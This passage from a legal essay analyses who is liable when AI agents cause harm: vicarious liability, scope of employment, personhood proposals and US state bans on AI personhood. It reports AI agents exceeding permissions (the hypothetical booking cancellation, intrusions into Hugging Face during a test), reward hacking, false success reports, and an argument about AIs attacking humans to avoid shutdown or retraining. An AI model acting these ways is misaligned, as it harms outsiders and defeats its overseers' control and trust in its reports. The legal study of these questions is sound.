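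Ayres and Balkin would hold three groups responsible: those who use an agent, those who design or train it, and those who host it for others. They are less clear about whether a *careful* user would be liable. They compare users to principals, who are responsible for what others do on their behalf. But they also explain that holding an agent to an objective standard means requiring reasonable care from the people behind it, which is ordinary negligence. On that reading, a careful restaurant group would owe nothing.

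*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) avoids this ambiguity by arguing for strict liability. Lior compares an AI agent to a judgment-proof employee. The victim can't collect anything from the agent, so the human principal has to pay. Lior borrows Balkin's illustration of a rabbi who answers for the golem he has made. Only the principal can respond to liability by taking precautions, buying insurance or using the agent less. Lior also considers comparisons with products, animals and "electronic persons", and argues that each still involves a human in control of something that cannot itself be liable.

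Lior appears to require only that the agent caused the damage. This is stricter than the rule for employers, who owe nothing when a delivery driver hits a pedestrian despite driving perfectly. Huberman objects that liability for every harm a machine causes would be "absolute liability", which is foreign to tort law.

Huberman's own proposal stays closer to the employment rule. It would treat AI agents as "pure legal agents without legal personhood", so their acts could make somebody else liable but they would owe nothing themselves. A court would decide whether an agent had committed a tort by comparing its outward behaviour with that of a reasonable person doing the same job. A self-driving car that missed a stop sign would be negligent only if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign.

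This test spares the court an expensive investigation of the software. Huberman draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the best way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, since trying to predict it by reading its code would be hopeless. Huberman admits that calling software a wrongdoer is a legal fiction, and takes no position on whether machines can have minds. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a similar approach, listing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, the paper separates who answers for an AI's conduct from whether the AI is a legal person.

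In the cheese case, the differences would show up if the haulier's website had wrongly listed the cheesemaker's slot as free and the agent had simply booked it.

| Proposal | Test for the agent's conduct | Who pays | Result if the site listed the slot as free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Usually reasonable care, whatever anyone intended | Users, designers or hosts | The restaurant group probably owes nothing |
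| Lior | Apparently only whether it caused the harm | Whoever controls the agent | The restaurant group pays |
| Huberman | What a reasonable person would have done | The deployer, meaning either the user or the seller | The restaurant group owes nothing, because a careful human would also have booked the slot |

On the original facts, the agent used a security flaw to cancel a stranger's booking. No reasonable buyer would have done that, so its conduct was wrongful under Huberman's test, and the cheesemaker doesn't need to show that the group was careless. The comparison with a human is less useful for jobs no human could do, such as making 10,000 bookings an hour, because a court would struggle to imagine a reasonable person doing them.

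### Breaking the rules for the employer's benefit

An employer is liable for only some of what its employees do, but that can include acts it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct other companies' buses. One driver pulled across a rival's bus anyway and damaged it. The company had to pay because he had been trying to win passengers for it.

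The result was different in a 2020 case about the British supermarket chain Morrisons. An internal auditor with a grudge against the company had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The American Restatement similarly excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

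The purchasing agent resembles the bus driver because it cancelled the pickup to get the salmon delivered. The restaurant group could not escape liability by showing that it had told the agent in writing to leave other customers' bookings alone, since the bus company was liable despite its own written instructions to the driver.

Scope of employment is wider than an agent's authority to make deals. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant whose boss wants a document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned a price, so the assistant's authority depends on whether they reasonably believed the boss would accept that choice. An assistant would have no authority to cancel a stranger's delivery, because they could not reasonably believe the boss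 wanted that. But an employer can still be liable in tort for an act it never authorised if the employee did it as a way of doing the job.

Software has no grudges or private life, so if the scope of employment depended only on motive, almost everything an agent did would fall within it. Reward hacking is harder to classify, because the agent serves the measure its makers chose but not their real aim. The closest human comparison is probably a bank clerk who opens accounts that customers never asked for to meet a sales target. The clerk wants a bonus and the bank may gain nothing, but the bank set the target. American courts generally require only that an employee acted partly for the employer, so the clerk is probably within scope. By the same reasoning, the agents that broke into Hugging Face to satisfy OpenAI's test were probably within scope too.

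Some courts look at the risk the job created rather than at the employee's motive. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship turned wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the drydock. The government had to pay because damage by sailors coming back drunk was a characteristic risk of running ships. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held a children's care home liable for sexual abuse by an employee because his job had given him intimate, parent-like control over the children. In a companion case, a recreation club was not liable for abuse by its programme director, whose work took place in groups and in public.

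This approach suits AI agents better because it doesn't require a court to find motives in software. Running hacking tests increases the risk that an agent will hack somebody, and giving an agent a browser and a payment card increases the risk of harmful bookings. Huberman would make deployers liable for such characteristic risks, but not for every harm. In one hypothetical case, a car programmed to experiment with saving energy starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery, and the fumes kill a passenger. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the risks of driving. That seems too generous to the deployer, which took on a new risk by letting the car experiment with its engine.

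In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would release the user from liability in more cases. An employer isn't liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao argues that an agent that replaces the user's goal with a new one is on a "computational frolic". The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. DeMott rejects the comparison, arguing that a malfunctioning program is still the user's tool. DeMott seems right that software can't have purposes of its own, but Yao's result may be fairer to a user who could not have prevented the change of goal.

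### Which company is the employer?

A human buyer usually has one employer, but several parties each control part of what an AI agent does. In the cheese case, the laboratory trained the model, the software firm decided which actions need approval, the restaurant group supplied the payment card, and the manager set the task.

Yao would divide liability by examining the agent's log, one harmful step at a time. A court would ask four questions:

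- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Do the recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, that the agent took without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor if the step was an unauthorised way of reaching the user's goal. If the step was unrelated to the goal, it is a frolic. The table applies this distinction to three of Yao's examples, which come from news reports, lawsuits and a software maintainer's account.

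| What the agent did | Comparison | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to arrange a talk or meetings at Davos, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs | Independent contractor | The companies that built or supplied the agent, if it had no spending cap or confirmation step; the user shares the blame if he gave it blanket authority |
| A companion chatbot drifted into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm | Frolic | The developer |
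| A coding agent published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code | Contractor at first, then closer to a frolic | The operator, depending on how much freedom it knowingly gave; the developer or deployer, if there was no review step |

A company that controls the logging would have to keep a tamper-evident record, and a court could hold missing logs against it. This would help the cheesemaker, who otherwise cannot find out which company's decision led to the cancellation.

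The purchasing agent cancelled the pickup in order to get a truck, so Yao's contractor comparison would apply. A customer who specifies only the result is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. The restaurant group might therefore not be vicariously liable, while the software firm could be liable for letting the agent cancel bookings without asking.

Courts distinguish employees from contractors partly by who provides the equipment, who bears the financial risk and who stands to profit. An AI agent has no equipment, money or profits of its own, so the comparison to a contractor is weak in this respect. When a customer isn't liable for a contractor, the victim can still sue the contractor, but nobody can sue the software. The software firm is more like a contractor, because it sells a purchasing service at its own risk and can insure itself.

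The law on hired-out workers offers a closer parallel. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who then injured someone. The hirer could tell the driver which cargo to move but not how to work the crane, so the authority was still liable as his employer. Similarly, the restaurant group tells the agent what to buy, while the software firm largely determines how the agent buys it.

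An English court can also make two employers liable for the same act. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in a factory and broke a sprinkler, which caused a flood. Two companies were each entitled to control his work, and the Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable in equal shares. This seems the best model for an agent whose deployer sets its permissions and whose developer sets its default behaviour. The laboratory looks less like an employer, because it has no part in running the agent.

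If a court applied the *Viasystems* rule to the cheese case, the cheesemaker could collect the full $40,000 from either company, and the one that paid could normally recover $20,000 from the other. But if the restaurant group paid and the software firm's terms cap what it owes its customers at $6,000, the group might recover only $6,000 and bear the other $34,000. The cap would not bind the cheesemaker, who could still sue the software firm for the full $40,000.

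Ayres and Balkin also give separate duties to the company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that offers it to the public. These are mostly duties of care, so each company can defend itself by showing that it was careful, and vicarious liability matters most when all of them were.

Huberman leaves policymakers to decide whether users or sellers should be vicariously liable. The agent pursues the user's goals, but its designers determined how it behaves. The usual reasons for making employers pay apply fairly well to a restaurant group, which profits from the agent's work and can buy insurance. They apply poorly to a private person who asks an agent to find a place in a fitness class, because that person can't retrain the agent or spread the cost over thousands of customers. In that case, the company that sold the agent is the better one to hold liable.

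### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has already applied agency law to a software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was not the employer.

The federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley's case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She contrasted this with selling a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants by its own criteria. It made no difference that Workday allegedly did the work through AI instead of human recruiters. The judge had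 to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim.

The ruling doesn't conflict with the Restatement, because the agent was Workday, the company, not its software. Mobley wanted to hold the agent itself liable for work the employers had handed over to it, whereas vicarious liability usually makes the employer liable for its agent's wrong. A court could use the same reasoning to treat the software firm in the cheese case as the restaurant group's purchasing agent, but *Mobley* rests on the wording of discrimination statutes that don't apply there.

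Mobley also didn't have to show that anybody was at fault. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but a screening method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever its maker intended. Negligence law has no equivalent rule. Even if a court accepted that the software firm was the restaurant group's agent, the cheesemaker would still have to prove that the firm had been careless, or persuade the court to judge the software's conduct as it would a person's.

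## Making the AI a legal person: proposals and bans

Huberman would let a court call an AI agent's conduct wrongful, but a human or a company would still have to pay. A bolder idea is to make the agent itself a legal person, able to own property, owe duties, sue and be sued. The cheesemaker could then sue the purchasing agent and collect from the agent's own money. No court or country has clearly accepted this. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) mentions one possible exception, a robot called Sophia. Saudi Arabia announced at a technology conference in 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen, but it never published any documents confirming this.

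### The European Parliament's change of mind

The best-known official proposal came from the European Parliament (2017), which asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people for damage by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a public register linking each robot to its fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund. The last option was to create a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members accepted that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human. They approved the resolution by 451 votes to 138, according to Parliament's official record, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

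The option on electronic persons provoked an open letter in April 2018. Euronews (2018) reports that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By June the letter had 257 signatures, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), which researchers at Utrecht University run. Gizmodo prints the main arguments:

- Parliament had overrated what robots could do, and was wrong to think that nobody could prove who was liable for a self-learning machine.
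- A robot with the legal status of a human would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans.
- A robot could not have the legal status of a company either, because a company has humans behind it who represent and direct it.

The claim that Parliament overrated robots is much less convincing now, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face surprised even OpenAI. But investigators traced that intrusion to a company, as the signatories would have expected.

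Parliament had not proposed the kind of legal personhood that raises the worry about human rights. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies and can abolish them, but it only *recognises* humans, whose basic rights follow from being human. They call this recognition "legal identity", and they think some future AI systems may strain a legal order that treats all AI systems as objects. An AI agent would need only the company's kind of personhood to pay damages, and they accept that today's liability cases may be manageable without either kind.

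The comparison with companies is the signatories' best argument, though perhaps not for the reason they gave. A purchasing agent usually has humans behind it, so it isn't clear why the cheesemaker shouldn't sue them.

The European Parliament came to share this view in its second resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which passed by 626 votes to 25. Parliament observed that harm by AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system, and concluded that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It wanted the operators to pay, meaning whoever controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it, and whoever continuously supplies the data and technical support. In the cheese case, these would be the restaurant group and the software firm. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly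 liable, but the Commission left that rule out of its 2022 proposals.

*Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (Papakonstantinou and de Hert, 2020) argues that the European Parliament was wrong to refuse, and asks when lawmakers should write new law instead of adapting existing law. The adaptations that followed do leave gaps. For example, the new Product Liability Directive provides no compensation to a company whose servers an agent enters. But strict liability for operators could have filled that gap without making AI a legal person.

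### Suing an agent with a fixed fund

Under a personhood law, the cheesemaker's claim might work like this:

1. Before selling the agent, the software firm registers it and deposits money in the agent's name.
2. The cheesemaker looks the agent up in the register and sues it.
3. The court compares the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable human buyer.
4. The agent's fund pays.

This addresses the responsibility gap because nobody has to show which human was careless. But the fund may be too small to cover every loss. Suppose it holds $50,000, which is enough for one $40,000 pallet. If the agent cancels ten pickups in one night, ten cheesemakers lose a total of $400,000. Each gets $5,000 from the fund and is $35,000 short. The table shows who bears the loss under different rules.

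| Rule | Agent's fund | Insurer | Companies behind the agent | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent is liable | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $350,000 |
| Only the agent is liable, but it must carry $250,000 of insurance | $50,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The agent pays first and the companies pay the rest | $50,000 | $0 | $350,000 | $0 |
| Negligence law, and a company was careless | None | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
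| Negligence law, and everyone was careful | None | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

Compared with negligence law, making only the agent liable gives victims $50,000 more when everyone was careful but $350,000 less when a company was careless. On these figures, and without insurance, victims receive more on average only if more than seven in eight such accidents happen despite everyone's care. The fund looks better if victims often fail to prove carelessness that did occur.

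Requiring the companies to pay whatever the fund can't cover protects victims fully, but the agent's personhood then adds very little. Compulsory insurance and a register don't depend on personhood either, since cars have both without being legal persons.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one legal person when the agent is software. If the firm runs 10,000 copies of the agent, giving each its own $50,000 fund would require a deposit of $500 million, while a single shared fund of $50,000 would leave $5 per copy. Hugging Face would have had the same trouble choosing a defendant, because the intruders were many agents running on two different models.

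### Companies, ships and a Roman precedent

A company's shareholders normally lose only the money they invested, however much the company owes. Lenders can protect themselves by checking the company's accounts or demanding a guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the company's taxi had no chance to do either. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had divided his New York taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the thin insurance alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. If AI agents were legal persons, a developer could limit its liability in the same way, by dividing its agents among separate companies or funds with little money to pay claims.

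Alexander and colleagues explain that a ship isn't a legal person, even though a claimant can sue it and a court can seize and sell it. Suing the ship lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, which would be useful to a victim who can't find out who runs an AI agent. Seizure puts pressure on a shipowner because there is no second copy of the ship, but a court that seized a copy of a model would take nothing from the developer. Auctioning the model to pay the victims could also put a dangerous system in a stranger's hands.

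Maritime law also shows how a limited fund can fail in a disaster. An American statute of 1851 lets shipowners who had no part in the fault limit their liability to what the ship and its freight are worth after the accident. When the *Titanic*'s owner invoked it, the remaining lifeboats and freight money were worth less than $100,000.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how a Roman slave, though not a legal person, could do business with a fund called a *peculium*. If the master had ordered a deal, he owed the whole debt. Otherwise, the slave's creditors could recover only up to the value of the fund. A similar rule would cap what the restaurant group owes the haulier, unless the manager had asked for twelve months. This might be fair to the haulier, who could check the fund before accepting the order, but it would not be fair to the cheesemaker, who never chose to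 deal with the agent.

### A shield for the makers, and companies run by software

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main case against electronic persons in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017). They accept that the law could make software a person, since personhood is a set of rights and duties that legislators can choose. But they object that humans would use it to avoid liability. A maker could keep the profits from an agent and leave the agent's victims to sue something that has little money and that a court can't effectively punish. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who did not sign the open letter, similarly told Gizmodo that personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers".

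Legal personality has harmed creditors in cases that did not involve software. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that its member states did not have to pay its debts because the council was a separate legal person.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law may already allow something close to an AI person. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members:

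1. A human sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The LLC's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The human leaves, and the LLC carries on without any members.

The program would control a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be sued, but would not be one itself. The third step is the weak point, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks careful drafting could avoid this, for instance by having two such LLCs own each other. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, doubts that courts would accept the arrangement, and they do not appear to have ruled on it.

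AI agents may run companies that are legal persons before any AI becomes a legal person itself. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, report that Delaware is exploring a single-member entity, similar to an LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely. They oppose this because they think machine-run companies would gradually take power away from humans. They want AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons, and their decisions to be readable in court.

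For liability, how much money the entity has matters more than who makes its decisions. If Delaware required a large fund or insurance, the cheesemaker might be better off suing such an entity than trying to prove negligence. If it didn't, the member could collect the profits from a careless agent while risking only the original investment.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI rights would make humans safer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers a capable AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. The humans may want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI may do better by attacking first. The scores below are invented, with the humans' score listed first.

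| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Humans attack the AI | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores one point more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both stayed peaceful. Now suppose the AI may own property and make enforceable contracts, and that trade adds 3 points to each side's score if both stay peaceful. Each side then gets 5 from peace, which is more than the 3 it would get from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

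Salib and Goldstein trust these rights more than a bare promise to treat AIs well, because humans also gain from trade and so have a reason to honor the rights. If an AI owned property, a court could also take it when the AI caused harm. The argument weakens if AI becomes so capable that humans have little to offer it. It also applies only to a system with lasting goals that money can serve, and a purchasing agent probably has no such goals.

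### Deterring software that can be copied or retrained

A fine deters a human who expects it and would rather keep the money. If the purchasing agent's training rewarded cheap, confirmed deliveries, an empty fund would not change how it chooses a truck. Engineers could train it to protect its fund, but it might then learn to hide accidents instead of avoiding them, since models already produce false reports of success in real coding work.

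Deleting an agent has little effect if the developer can start another copy. An order to destroy every copy would deter the developer more than the agent. An agent that could set up companies might also move to a new one and leave its debts with the old one, as some human directors do.

Retraining is more promising, though it is closer to a repair than a punishment. A single correction can reach every copy of a model, whereas prison changes one offender at best. In OpenAI's later experiment, different instructions and controls made its model far less likely to compromise infrastructure, which suggests how large the effect can be. But somebody has to pay for the correction and test it. The developer has much more reason to do so if it is liable itself than if the judgment is against the agent's own fund.

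Fines might deter a future AI system much as they deter a company's managers if the system had stable goals, a continuous identity and plans that depended on its savings. Before relying on that deterrence, courts would need evidence that the system responded to penalties, and its own statements would not be enough.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. Developers would design agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal orders from users. The law would recognize that an agent can break a rule without making it a legal person that can own property.

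A law-following purchasing agent would have recognised that it had no permission to open the cheesemaker's booking and told the manager it couldn't find a truck. If it cancelled the pickup anyway, its breach of duty could be the wrongful act that a vicarious liability claim currently lacks. A statute would still have to make the restaurant group or the software firm liable for that act, because an agent without property can't pay damages.

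The proposal depends on engineering that does not yet work reliably. For example, one of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was real and carried on. Laws are also vague and differ between places, so even a well-designed agent will sometimes have to guess. And the proposal does nothing about harm that is legal, such as two pricing agents learning to keep haulage rates high without any agreement.

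Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" also avoids personhood, but its purpose is to find the responsible humans. They would have a court examine three features of an AI system:

- what goal its behaviour pursued, as a substitute for evidence of intent
- what consequences it could predict, as a substitute for foresight
- what safeguards it had, as a substitute for the standard of care

The court would then draw a graph of how developers, deployers, users and other AI systems contributed to the harm. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's request was lawful. The court would use the graph to identify whoever let the first agent create others without limits on what they could copy.

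They are more hopeful here about tracing causes than they were earlier. A graph is easier to adopt than personhood because it organises evidence for existing claims. But it can't show fault if every company took reasonable care.

### What the American bans change

While scholars debated personhood, several American states began to forbid it, though AI was often an afterthought in these bans. Liebman recounts that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with the sponsor of Idaho's bill because it feared that farm animals would gain legal rights. The sponsor's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Those terms could have included humans and companies, so a second draft added the word "nonhuman" and an exception for companies.

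Later sponsors were more clearly responding to AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

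| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for reading state statutes, without an express ban | Became law in 2023 |
| Utah | Courts, legislators and other public bodies may not grant or recognise AI personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software or machines | Became law in April 2026 |
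| Oklahoma | Would bar AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but apparently not enacted |
| Ohio | Would bar AI personhood, property and company offices, and assign responsibility for harm | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota among the states with bans, but Liebman explains that the state's legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy lists the Tennessee law (*HB 849*, 2025). Oklahoma's bill probably died, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes the Kentucky plan. Missouri,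 South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June.

A court could still strike down Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires or requires a review as the science of consciousness develops. This objection matters little for liability, because a company can owe damages without being conscious.

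The bans hardly change who pays today. Courts already treat AI agents as tools, so the cheesemaker would have the same claims in Idaho as in a state with no ban. The bans rule out suing an agent that has its own fund, an option no state had offered. They also don't make humans liable if they were careful.

A ban could even make it harder to help victims. Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. A defendant might argue that a Utah court can't find that an agent broke a legal duty, as Huberman and O'Keefe would like, because that would recognise that the agent has an obligation. The better answer is probably that the word "and" means the definition requires rights too, and an agent would have none under either proposal.

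Ohio's bill is different because it also allocates responsibility. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, any harm an AI system causes "is the responsibility of the owner or user" who directed or employed it. Read literally, this imposes strict liability, so the restaurant group would owe the $40,000 however careful it had been. But under another clause, poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would be unnecessary if owners always had to pay. The definition of "owner" also includes anyone who creates an AI system, while a separate clause makes developers liable only for defects. A court would have to reconcile these provisions to determine who is liable and for how much.

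The bans in force also mostly don't affect companies run by software, because the legal person in Bayern's scheme is the LLC, not the program. Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI as a director, manager or in a similar role. It would also let victims recover damages from a parent company that had deliberately given an AI subsidiary too little money to pay for the harm it caused. That clause addresses the danger Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned about more directly than a ban on personhood does, since a developer who wants a shield from liability can already use an ordinary company.
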